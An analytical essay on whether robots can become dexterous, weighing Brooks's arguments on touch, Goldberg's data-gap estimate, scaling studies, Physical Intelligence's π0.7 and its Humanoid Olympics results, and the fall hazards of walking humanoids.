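Brooks's claim that robots are being trained on the wrong data is hardest to reconcile with how Niu and colleagues trained theirs. They started with 22,889 hours of video filmed from the point of view of people using their hands, and converted the people's arm and hand motions into a form a robot could learn from. They then used the 100 hours of robot recordings that included touch data, and finally about 100 demonstrations of each task. They also tried leaving out the first two stages.

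| Earlier training | Average success, six tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 18% |
| Robot recordings with touch | 34% |
| Human video | 45% |
| Both | 65% |

These figures include partial credit for tasks with several stages. Human video helped more than the touch recordings, but there was over 200 times as much of it. In a separate comparison on twelve tasks, a model trained on human video without touch averaged 35%, while one with touch but no human video averaged 15%. Recordings of human behaviour also gave better results in Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes.

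Video is useful data for dexterity, so Brooks goes too far when he calls it the wrong data. His narrower claim, that video "alone can't possibly be enough", is better supported. The video-trained model without touch scored 68% at turning pages but only 19% at opening a lock and 12% at refilling tablets. Niu and colleagues raised the lock and tablet scores to 47% and 41% by adding touch and the rest of their training method.

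One of Brooks's readers raised the strongest objection to even the narrower claim. Perhaps enough video would make touch unnecessary, just as language models mastered language from text. Sceptics used to say that a machine couldn't do this, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt. Brooks himself wrote in the essay that the models managed without the experience of the world that everyone had expected them to need.

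The comparison is worth taking seriously, especially since Brooks misjudged GPT-3. But a page of text contains every word the model has to learn to predict, whereas a video of someone tightening a jar lid looks much the same whether they press gently or hard, and the robot has to get the pressure right. More video would help it guess the usual pressure for an ordinary jar but wouldn't help much with a stuck lid. The reader also doubted that anyone could collect enough recordings, which is a separate question.

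Robot-learning researchers have mostly answered Brooks by adding touch. Abbeel and Goldberg co-wrote *T-Rex*, which opens by saying that researchers have long considered a quick response to touch crucial for human-level dexterity. Levine told Patel that dexterity was "obviously" one of the things his company had to get right, and he co-wrote two papers on robots with touch, in 2024 and 2025, that Niu and colleagues cite. The researcher Chris Paxton wrote that at least a dozen people had asked him whether he agreed with Brooks's essay, and that he didn't. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* quotes him but doesn't include his reasons. It also reports a more general reply from researchers, that they can add touch sensors or use the robot's own internal readings while a person operates it, though it isn't clear whether either will be cheap enough.

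Brooks would welcome much of this. In the essay he praised a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the operator's gloved hand and copies its finger movements. Sensors on the robot hand record what it touches, while the operator feels the resistance at the joints. He called this a step beyond collecting only video. He thinks the big companies would probably reach their goals sooner if they spent a fifth as much but gave all of it to university researchers.

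### Following a plan by feel

Brooks also objects to what the robots learn. The usual kind of network maps current sensor readings to current actions. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. He tentatively suggests that the plan might be a finite state machine, a set of steps with rules for when to move from one to another.

Some robot researchers were already working on something like this. Reactive Diffusion Policy, which came out a few months before the essay, has a slow part that plans a movement and a fast part that corrects it by touch. In *T-Rex*, one part of the network similarly plans 16 steps ahead from the camera images, and another adjusts the plan at every fourth step using the latest touch readings.

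The results are mixed. When Niu and colleagues made both parts of their network run at the same pace, average success fell only from 65% to 60%. Reactive Diffusion Policy, which uses touch, averaged 6% in their tests and did slightly worse than plain Diffusion Policy in Xiang and colleagues' tests. These plans are also very short, whereas Brooks seems to be thinking of whole jobs, in which feeling the match slip might make you go back and pick it up again. This is the least tested part of his argument. He hasn't shown that a network can't learn such plans from enough examples, and he says himself that plenty of research remains to be done.

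### Hands that come with touch sensors

Niu and colleagues used hands made by Sharpa. The company's Wave hand can move in 22 independent ways, and each finger measures force and how its surface deforms. The hand seems at first to refute Brooks, who wrote that robots would need a level of touch sensing that nobody had yet built, even in a laboratory.

Brooks was asking for hands with touch, so a company that buys them is accepting his diagnosis, not refuting it. The hands don't fully meet his demand, since *T-Rex* had no dense sensing in the palms and still failed more than half the time at opening a lock. Brooks also wants fingers that last. He wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough strength and working life for industry, which is why the gripper maker Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of simple grippers with two parallel fingers. Xiang and colleagues had to cover their touch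 sensors with a protective layer to reduce wear, and Yang and colleagues found that readings changed when they replaced a pad.

A robot that became dexterous using only cameras would prove Brooks wrong about touch. If a robot with touch-sensing hands became dexterous before 2036, he would be right about touch but wrong about the date. In the essay he predicts that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He bases that date on his general rule about the delay between a demonstration and a product rather than on his argument about touch, so you can accept that whole argument and still expect good hands sooner.

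### "Pathetic" beyond 2036

Brooks predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He says the forecast covers the ten years from 2026 to 2035, and he plans to judge it on 1 January 2036. In January 2026 he added that dexterity might improve markedly in that time and still be pathetic. This makes the forecast hard to disprove, because he hasn't said how much robot hands would have to improve before he no longer considered their dexterity pathetic.

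It is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction that dexterous hands would be generally available by 2040. If hands are still pathetic at the start of 2036, they would have to become both dexterous and generally available within five years. That would be remarkably quick by Brooks's own rules, so he probably no longer believes the 2040 date.

Researchers could use the tests in *ContactBench 1.0* to score how dexterous a robot is. The tests consist of 36 everyday tasks, such as plugging in a charger, taking one key from a bunch and picking up several screws in one grasp. Any laboratory can 3D-print the objects, and each task has a written definition of success. Several tasks resemble things that Brooks said in January 2026 no humanoid company had shown on video, such as handling several small objects at once with one hand.

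π0.5 succeeded in 85 of 180 attempts (47%) at the six tasks Xiang and colleagues tried, after separate training for each task. It turned a doorknob every time but picked up a thin card only twice in 30 attempts. Most adults could do all six tasks almost without fail, so Brooks's adjective is harsh but defensible in 2026.

When π0.5 succeeded, it took between 0.87 and 2.05 times as long as the human demonstrators, who were using a hand-held gripper with two fingers and had to watch what they were doing through its camera. Scoring a forecast about human hands would require timing people doing the same tasks with their bare hands.

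A fair test at the end of 2035 would use the best robot hand that customers could buy, since Brooks wrote "deployable", with no special training for these tasks. If the hand failed half of them, his prediction should count as correct. If it completed nine in ten and took no more than twice as long as a person, "pathetic" would be the wrong word. Results in between would leave room for argument, but much less than there is now. The 36 tasks leave out cloth and other soft objects, so the test would also need some laundry, perhaps from the list of household challenges by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson.

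Lighting a match would make a good extra test, because Brooks chose the task himself and the human times are already on film. A robot that took 28 seconds would be as fast as a person with numb fingertips. That much dexterity might be enough for plenty of housework, and Levine's robot housekeeper could be worth having even if Brooks is right that today's humanoids will not become dexterous.

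## Ken Goldberg's data gap and the dispute over whether data will be enough

Brooks thinks robot companies are collecting the wrong data, while Ken Goldberg thinks they have far too little data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) accepts that end-to-end learning will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts that it will do so soon.

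### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg starts from an estimate that a person would need around 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models. He credits the figure to a November 2024 social-media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, Levine's company.

You can roughly check the 100,000-year figure for text. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, for 100,000 years would read about 13 trillion words, close to the amount developers of the largest language models were using at the time.

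Robots instead need video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of teleoperated work, which many people and robots had recorded in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized robot dataset would be ready in 100,000 years. He can't have meant this as a forecast, since he also hopes to see general-purpose robots in his lifetime.

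The calculation assumes that data collection won't speed up, which proved wrong almost immediately. In 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had trained on more than 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of real-world manipulation data, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field. The equipment has also become cheaper. A four-armed teleoperation kit now costs a bit over $30,000, about as much as a single arm used to, according to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary from the data side.

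If a collection of 31 years of data doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in a little under 12 years, around 2037. If it grew tenfold every year, it would get there around 2029. Goldberg's gap is therefore compatible with either Brooks's date or Levine's, depending on how fast the collections grow. Goldberg and Euchner (2026) still centred their discussion on the shortage the following January, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

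Robots at work could collect data much faster than paid operators. A hundred thousand years of continuous operation is 876 million hours. The table assumes each robot works 20 hours a day, every day.

| Robots at work | Hours logged per year | Years to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 million | 120 |
| 10,000 | 73 million | 12 |
| 100,000 | 730 million | 1.2 |

Ten thousand robots is a plausible number, since *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary, puts worldwide shipments of humanoids in 2025 at roughly 15,000. It would be harder to find 20 hours of useful work a day for them, because humanoids can't yet do much.

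### What an hour of data is worth

An hour of robot work is hard to compare with an hour of reading. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour. A robot that gets 50 commands a second receives 180,000 in the same time and films the results with several cameras, so it produces far more raw data. But most of its camera frames are nearly identical to the one before, which is rarely true of pages of text.

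The gap can disappear if you measure data by volume. Yann LeCun has observed, Scientific American reports, that a four-year-old has taken in vastly more visual information than a language model gets from its training text. A four-year-old can also put on a sock, so physical skill can't in principle require 100,000 years of experience, although today's training methods might.

Robots don't start from nothing either, because a VLA inherits general knowledge from images and text. *Physical AI* also cites a study in which a pretrained robot model matched a network trained on a single task, using a fifth to a third as much data for that task. That saving is useful, but 100,000 years of data is still over 3,000 times as much as Generalist's collection.

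Hours of practice can also be a poor measure of what a robot learns. OpenAI's robot hand practised in simulation for at least a few per cent of Goldberg's total hours, but learned only to turn a cube.

### Why variety matters more than repetition

In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues measured how much it helps to repeat demonstrations in the same environment, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises their results. They recorded demonstrations in different environments, each with its own object. Extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 50 per environment, whether there were eight environments (about 400 demonstrations in total), 16 (about 800) or 32 (about 1,600). A network trained in 32 environments succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places.

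This fits Levine's remark that a model soon learns very little from repetitive work, even if the robot keeps logging 7,300 hours a year.

Larger collections show the same effect. *HubEgo-100K* also describes DROID, a shared set of 350 hours of robot data from 564 scenes. Adding it to the training data raised success rates over the next best alternative by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and 17 in unfamiliar ones. A subset with the same amount of data from fewer scenes did worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 1 between how varied a set of demonstrations was and success on simulated tasks.

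*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested variety at a larger scale, using first-person video of people. The researchers built two series of training sets, each growing from 100 to 5,000 hours. One kept a fixed range of scenes and 2,288 tasks, while the other started with 62 tasks and gained variety as the hours increased. Success rose faster in the series that gained variety, and its advantage in slope was more than twice as large in unfamiliar scenes as in the standard test (4.73 against 2.02). Some of this advantage may be because the series that started with 62 tasks performed worse at first and had more room to improve.

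Another kind of repetition is training on the same recordings more than once. *Mind to Hand* (2025) applied a formula developed for language models, in which each further pass through the data is worth less than the one before. The drop is a fraction of about 1 − e^(−1/R), where R is a constant fitted to the data. If R were 15, each pass would be worth about 6% less than the last, and endless repetition would add no more than about 15 new datasets of the same size would. The formula closely predicted the robot model's errors on recordings held back from training.

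#### How far the curves can be trusted

Lin and colleagues found that robots' success in new places followed roughly a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data removes about the same fraction of the remaining failures. The early gains are encouraging, but later ones require much more data. If ten times as much data halved a robot's failure rate, cutting it from 40% to 5% would take a thousand times as much.

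Generalist also reported a power law. Its models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. But the company measured how well a model predicts recorded movements. *Physical AI* warns that researchers haven't established a dependable link between prediction error and success on a real robot, and that controlled studies are still rare. Each movement a robot makes affects the situation it faces next, so a small error can put it in a position that no demonstration covered.

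Precise work may need far more data. *Physical AI* gives a formula from a simulation study for the number of demonstrations, N, needed to reach a fixed success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

Here P is the error the task tolerates, c is a limit on the robot's precision, and m and n are constants fitted to the results. With invented values of m = 1 millimetre and n = 1, and logarithms to base 10, a task that tolerates one millimetre more error than the limit needs 100 demonstrations. A task with a margin of half a millimetre needs 1,000, one with a quarter of a millimetre needs 100,000, and with margins close enough to zero no realistic amount of data is enough.

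Clearing toys off a floor is far from that limit, but fitting a key into a lock may be close to it. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision and breadth as largely separate problems and notes that robot researchers have mostly worked on breadth.

There is also little evidence about robots that keep learning at work, the case that matters most to Levine and Goldberg. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly cover training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt.

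### Engineering first, data later

Goldberg wants to get robots into paid work by combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the job into modules that they can test, repair or replace separately. One module might calculate which joint angles will put the gripper in a given place, and another might plan a path there. The robot becomes reliable enough to sell, and the data it collects at work then improves it and helps it learn related skills.

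His examples are Waymo and his own company, Ambi Robotics. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and collected 22 years of data, which works out at about 520 packages an hour for each machine. Each machine drops a package a few times an hour, which is less than 1% of the packages it sorts. Ambi later used its data to help develop a machine that stacks packages.

This is a deployment flywheel like Levine's, except that it starts with hand-written engineering. It has been more reliable than anything Physical Intelligence has reported from its partners, although sorting parcels is easier than folding laundry. Goldberg's argument for it has weakened since 2025, because Weave and Ultra now have paying customers for robots that run on learned models.

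His plan also produces hours of data more readily than varied data. Twenty-two years of sorting parcels yields data on a huge range of parcels but none on dirty pans. Goldberg expects robots to spread from one skill to the next, but he doesn't say what steps would lead from a sorting centre to a kitchen, or how long they would take.

### The debate in *Science Robotics*

The journal published a debate alongside Goldberg's editorial. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out arguments that six roboticists made on stage in Atlanta that May, with Goldberg as moderator. The organisers assigned the sides, so the opening speeches are not a reliable guide to what the speakers believe. According to Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, the speakers defended an extreme position for three minutes and then moved towards their own opinions,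 which all fell somewhere in between.

Daniela Rus of MIT argued for data. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes her as saying that physics gives clean models for controlled environments, but "the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse." Her laboratory puts sensors on volunteers while they chop vegetables and records their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. But she told the audience that transformers, the networks behind language models, don't suit robots, and that other designs need less data.

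Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, described a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. He is enthusiastic about data, but he said that solving robotics "may take decades", so he is not committed to Levine's date.

Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech said that data gives a fragmented field a common foundation, and that researchers must do a lot of empirical work before they can explain why it succeeds. *The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, a written addendum to the debate, makes the same case by comparison with steam engines, which people built before they understood thermodynamics. It calls data necessary but leaves open whether data is sufficient.

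On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". She thinks intelligence combines built-in knowledge with data, and that the question is how much of each a robot needs. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the cost of collecting demonstrations and training on them. He added that a system that handles more than 99 per cent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest.

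Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL said that new data is valuable only if it contains new information, which makes it wasteful to collect more data just for scale. The scaling studies support her point about repetitive data. They give less support to her side's larger claim that data will not be enough, because the researchers improved results by adding more varied recordings, without writing better models of the physics.

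None of the six argued that robots could do without data, and Goldberg himself expects learned systems to overtake his engineering. The remaining disagreement is about how much to build in by hand and how long the learning will take.

### Whether simulation could supply the missing hours

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once without wearing out their grippers, so simulation is an obvious way to add the missing hours of training data. Goldberg agrees that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. He thinks it is unreliable for handling objects, because the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface, which are hard to measure and harder to model. He writes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

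OpenAI's cube-turning hand failed too often to be useful, which supports his view. Having robots practise in simulation and then on real machines, as Everyday Robots did, seems more promising, and Skild AI still relies on simulation for pretraining.

Simulation also makes the two sides of the debate harder to separate, because synthetic data, which someone in the Atlanta audience asked about, comes from a model that somebody had to build.

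Goldberg was equally doubtful about internet video. He estimated that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, but he didn't expect anyone to extract precise three-dimensional hand movements from it in the foreseeable future. That now looks too pessimistic about human video in general, because *T-Rex*, which he co-wrote a year later, reported large gains from first-person recordings of people's hands.

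### What π0.7 did with an air fryer

If a robot needed separate data for every chore, even a huge collection would leave it unable to use an unfamiliar appliance. Language models avoid this problem by combining skills. One that can translate into French and write in a particular data format can produce a French translation in that format. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reported the first signs of the same ability in the company's robots.

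The team asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having recorded any demonstrations of the task. With only that instruction, the robot completed just part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team then used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each step. After that, the robot could do the task without coaching. Nobody had to teleoperate it. If this works for many chores, an owner could teach a robot by talking to it, and the data gap would matter less.

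In a second test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never folded laundry. It had learned the task on a smaller robot and changed its grip to suit the bigger one. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators controlling the big arms for this task for the first time.

The training method also matters to the argument about variety. Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* that a network trained on a mixture of good and bad attempts tends to average them. They labelled the recordings with details such as speed, quality and mistakes, so that at run time they could ask for a fast, top-quality attempt. In a laundry test, adding worse recordings could harm a model trained without these labels, but it improved the model trained with them. Labelling therefore lets a company use many recordings it would otherwise throw away.

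The team then retrained the model without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and trained another without a random fifth. The model without the most varied data did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks, even though both had the same amount of data.

π0.7 also matched the separate versions of π\*0.6 that the company had trained for espresso, boxes and laundry. So one model can hold several polished skills, which partly answers the worry that the flywheel has to start again for every chore. But it learned partly from recordings of those specialists, and each of them had needed its own practice first.

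Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It is hard to say what counts as new. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data in DROID. It disclosed these in the launch post and argued that they looked quite different from what the robot did in the test. That is plausible, but the robot was still generalising from a little relevant data, even if it generalised a long way, and an ordinary home might contain a task for which there is none.

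### What Hurst and LeCun object to

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review published *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*, which includes objections from Jonathan Hurst and Yann LeCun. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the article, Hurst thinks the premise that more training data is the answer is fundamentally flawed. He says it is easy to build a robot that looks like a person and far harder to build one that moves like one.

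In line with Hurst's complaint, Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told Quanta Magazine (2026) that for robots to work like humans, "we have to master physics", by which he meant force and inertia. Like Brooks's complaint, this is about the kind of data companies record, which they can change.

Hurst estimated in the same article that robots were ten years from doing useful work in homes. Two months later he put home chores 20 to 30 years away. He may have been answering different questions, since a robot can be useful long before it does most chores, but the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

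LeCun told the Davos conference in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that methods that succeeded with language don't work for robots. He proposes world models instead, which still have to learn from data. A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next, so that a robot can evaluate the consequences of an action before taking it.

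The article also said that robots like today's were highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data. That was fair in July 2025, when *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) said the leading models struggled with new objects, places, tasks and robots. The claim is too strong for π0.7, which succeeded more often than not on the new tasks its developers chose.

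Part of that success came from an idea close to LeCun's. π0.7 can use a small world model that generates a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, and the robot then tries to make the scene match. The pictures were critical to its success in one test, where the team asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge even though all its recordings showed only the reverse.

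## A sceptic's household tasks, attempted by Physical Intelligence

The arguments about touch and data would be easier to settle if a sceptic chose the tasks and a robot-learning company then tried them. Something close to this happened in late 2025. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works closely with Brooks at Robust.AI, published a list of household tasks meant to be too hard for existing methods. Three months later, Physical Intelligence had done most of them.

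In September 2025, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set fifteen tasks in five events. He promised to send a medal to the makers of the first robot to complete each task. Holson wrote the list because the World Humanoid Robot Games, which included robot kickboxing, had disappointed him, and he thought people cared far more about chores.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
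| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | The same with a self-closing door and a lever handle | The same, but pulling the door |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Fix a dress shirt's inside-out sleeve, hang it up and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a lock with a key |
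| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog-poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

Brooks recommended the list in his essay on dexterity that month, saying that "any eight year old human can do" the tasks. He added that it would be easy to think of another fifteen or thirty.

### Why the tasks were supposed to be hard

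The method Holson saw working in 2025 was imitation learning, with hundreds of demonstrations of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. He listed four limits, and admitted that each had exceptions:

- The operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, and the robot can't do better than its operator.
- Neither the operator nor the network can do much more with the fingers than open and close them.
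- The robot has no sense of touch.
- Its movements are accurate only to about one to three centimetres, a figure he guessed from watching videos.

A robot can fold a towel within all four limits, because it can pinch the cloth, pull it about and see how it lies. Holson therefore thought the many laundry videos gave a misleading idea of what robots could do next. He picked tasks that would push researchers beyond those limits. Spreading peanut butter seemed to need force feedback, and handling a key or a sock a hand with several nimble fingers.

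To win, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working by itself. The robot could have wheels, but a factory machine for peeling oranges didn't qualify. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson took in his own demonstrations. A later team could win by being at least 25% faster than the current winner.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* reports that Holson expected the challenges to last for years. In the interview itself, he gave a shorter estimate of a month or two for some bronze tasks and up to a year and a half for the hardest. In his original post, though, he had put the dress shirt task three to ten years away. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025 for getting a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds.

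### What Physical Intelligence's robots did

Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The team started with its latest model, based on π0.6, and trained it further for these tasks. Most of the work was recording demonstrations. The team used under nine hours of data for most tasks and about eight for the sock. The robots had simple pincer grippers, and some were fixed in place.

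Physical Intelligence counted ten tasks as completed: the hardest door, the T-shirt, the sock, the dog-poop bag, and all the tool and wet jobs. A robot also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count that because the robot used a metal tool. Scientific American's total of 11 presumably includes the orange. The dress shirt was impossible because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

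On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence described them as often inconsistent, and said it hadn't done everything it could to make them reliable. A family would not keep a robot that failed to wash the pan half the time, but Holson's rules didn't require reliability, so publishing the average was more useful than winning the medals. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and even one that succeeds 10% of the time would probably produce a winning video within seven.

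The team also trained a standard image-and-text model on the tasks, without the earlier robot training that had gone into π0.6. This model never completed a task, and on average got 9% of the way through. π0.6's earlier training on other jobs evidently helped a great deal, which is a kind of transfer, but it's less clear what π0.6 had learned from it. The comparison model had to learn how to move a robot arm at all from a few hours of data, so some of the gap may come from basic control rather than any general understanding of pans and socks.

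Physical Intelligence concludes that Moravec's paradox comes from a lack of data. People post very little online about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. On this view, a company only has to teach a robot a set of chores varied enough that each new one takes little data. The December results fit that view, but they come from a single comparison that the company ran on its own model.

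### Turning a key without a sense of touch

Using a key is the task that bears most directly on Brooks's argument about touch. The robot picked the key up from a table, turned it round with its grippers without putting it down, lined it up with the lock, pushed it in and twisted. A person does much of this by feel. If the key catches on the edge of the keyhole, you notice the resistance and wiggle it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) quotes Holson calling the task "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing".

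When Holson visited the company, he learned that its robots had no force sensors. He told Scientific American that a wrist camera very close to the fingers lets the robot judge force by sight. When the robot grips something, both the rubber on its fingers and the object bend. When it spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 paper describes a network that receives the robot's joint positions along with the camera images. If an arm has stopped moving while the network is still commanding it to push, it has probably hit something. A robot without touch sensors may therefore still get some information about contact, though much less than a fingertip would provide.

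Physical Intelligence showed the robot opening a lockbox and a door. According to Rivière and Denain, it took about five times as long as a person. They found no demonstration with any other lock, and they noticed that the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it was trained specifically on those locks. A familiar lock needs about the same push every time, so a robot can learn it from demonstrations. A stiff lock or a badly cut key would be a much better test of whether the robot can judge force.

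Physical Intelligence also changed the task. Holson's version starts with someone dropping a keyring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and he later listed a one-handed version as still unclaimed. A person using one hand shuffles the keys with their fingers until the right one sticks out. Pincers can't do that, so the one-handed version would test hands in a way that the two-gripper version doesn't.

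### Holson's verdict

Holson conceded quickly, and the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts". He had thought the tasks needed force feedback, many-fingered hands and robots built to get wet, but pincers and cameras were enough. He told Scientific American that the answer was apparently to "just throw more video demonstrations at it".

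This is strong evidence against the claim that such tasks are out of reach without touch. Brooks had told a reader of his essay that current approaches wouldn't learn dexterous tasks at all, and a close colleague of his had chosen these tasks because they looked too hard. The result is weaker evidence against the rest of Brooks's case. He wrote in the essay that a robot hand shown doing one task in a video doesn't "generalize at all well beyond that task", and the December robots needed extra training for every job. The gripper stopped the robot from hanging the shirt or peeling the orange by hand, and more data would not have fixed that.

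Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. Counting from the mid-2026 interview, that means 2032 at the earliest, two years after Levine's median. He had expected to wait much longer before even a demonstration of something useful in a human space was plausible. He still expects a long delay between a video and a product, as with driverless cars.

His main worry is reliability on unfamiliar objects. He said the robot might fail with a different sock on a different table under different lighting, and each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. If one sock on one table takes nine hours of data, two such steps, perhaps to any sock and then to any room, would bring it to 900 hours. A hundred chores would then need 90,000 hours, about a third of what Generalist AI had already collected in 2025. A third step would bring the total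 to 900,000 hours, more than three times that collection. These numbers are very rough, and skills shared between chores should reduce them, but the total depends heavily on how many steps a real home requires.

### Later attempts

Sunday Robotics, another company that puts cameras on the wrists, won the bronze medal for rolling matched socks. In April 2026 the Chinese company Robotera (星动纪元) announced that it had beaten Physical Intelligence on three tasks, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

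Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that Robotera's robot opened a lock in 49 seconds, against 66 for Physical Intelligence's robot, which was just enough to meet Holson's 25% rule. It turned a sock inside out in 64 seconds after training on 120 examples, compared with the 176 that Physical Intelligence had used. It also peeled an orange in 1 minute 47 seconds, faster than Physical Intelligence's robot and without the tool that robot had needed.

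The orange is the most interesting of these, because Holson had listed it as unclaimed and Physical Intelligence had called it impossible with its gripper. Neither article includes a success rate or any confirmation from Holson, so all three results are good evidence that a robot can do the task but little evidence of how often it succeeds. Machine Heart also reports that an error of one to three millimetres would ruin an attempt, a tolerance ten times finer than Holson had thought robots could achieve.

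Physical Intelligence has since reduced the need for separate training. Its π0.7 model, released the same month, could take out a bin bag and peel vegetables without extra training for either. Both resemble Holson's tasks, but the question about unfamiliar locks remains open. In the paper, Physical Intelligence acknowledges that earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless engineers tuned them for the task.

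Holson set a harder second round of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* early in 2026. Robots are asked to separate an egg yolk, hammer in a nail, open a granola bar and sort a hand of cards without revealing it. The hardest task is putting a cover on a duvet, which a robot has 46 minutes to do. Holson compared today's robots to a three-year-old with the patience of a computer.

Humanoids still struggled to hammer nails that August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, although they broke sprinting records, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026). In the contest for robot hands, a person controlled the winning hand throughout the nail-fixing event, according to *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* by MANUS, which makes the glove the operator wore. That hand would therefore not have qualified for one of Holson's medals.

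### Rules for a better test

The most useful change would be to stop teams from training on the objects in the test. Holson published his tasks in advance, so a company could practise with the same lock it later filmed. An organiser could buy ten locks the day before and fit them to doors in houses the team had never visited. Some of the chores should also be a surprise, and the same model should have to do all the chores without further training between them. Results under those rules would be much more informative about Levine's robot housekeeper, which would have to use its owner's new pan without nine hours of demonstrations first.

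Teams should also have to report every attempt. If a robot opened 29 unfamiliar locks in a row, you could be about 95% confident that its true success rate was above 90%. One uncut video can't justify that kind of confidence. Holson no longer requires videos at normal speed, because he found it impossible to get companies to post them. A clock in the picture would let viewers work out the robot's real speed even if the video was sped up.

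He has improved the scoring of the cleaning tasks. Some readers complained that robots were waving the sponge around without getting anything clean, so the second round includes a large ketchup spill, and the counter must have no residue at the end. It would also help if the inspector had no stake in the result. The newsletter writer who quoted Holson was working with NIST, the US standards agency, on humanoid challenges for a conference in Santa Clara on 6–9 December 2026.

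None of these changes would isolate the effect of touch. Each team could do that by repeating the Toyota Research Institute's comparison of one robot with and without touch, on a job such as finding a key in a coat pocket. Scientific American asked Holson how robots would manage it, and he said we don't know yet.

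## Whether walking humanoids can be safe near people

Physical Intelligence fixed some of its robots in place for Holson's chores, so those robots couldn't fall over. A household humanoid would have to walk near people, including children, while carrying things like the greasy pan. When Brooks made his ten-year forecast about hands, he also predicted that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe for people to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical design.

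Meanwhile he advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He told a reader of his essay on dexterity that he had been far too close to a Digit, Agility's two-legged robot, when it fell over a few years earlier, and that he hadn't dared go near a walking one since.

### What happens when you cut the power

A two-legged robot may fall when its motors stop, whereas a four-wheeled one normally stays upright. ISO's draft standard *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

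People's bodies do some of the work of walking mechanically. Brooks points out that a simple walking toy can go down a gentle slope without a motor, and that our tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next. Today's humanoids have stiff legs and powerful electric motors. Most balance using a version of a method over 50 years old, in which force sensors in the soles help the controller keep the point that supports the robot's weight within its footprint.

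When the robot starts to tip, its motors use a lot of energy to correct it. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and get rid of the surplus energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the legs can swing freely with that energy still in them, and the fast-moving metal may hit anyone nearby.

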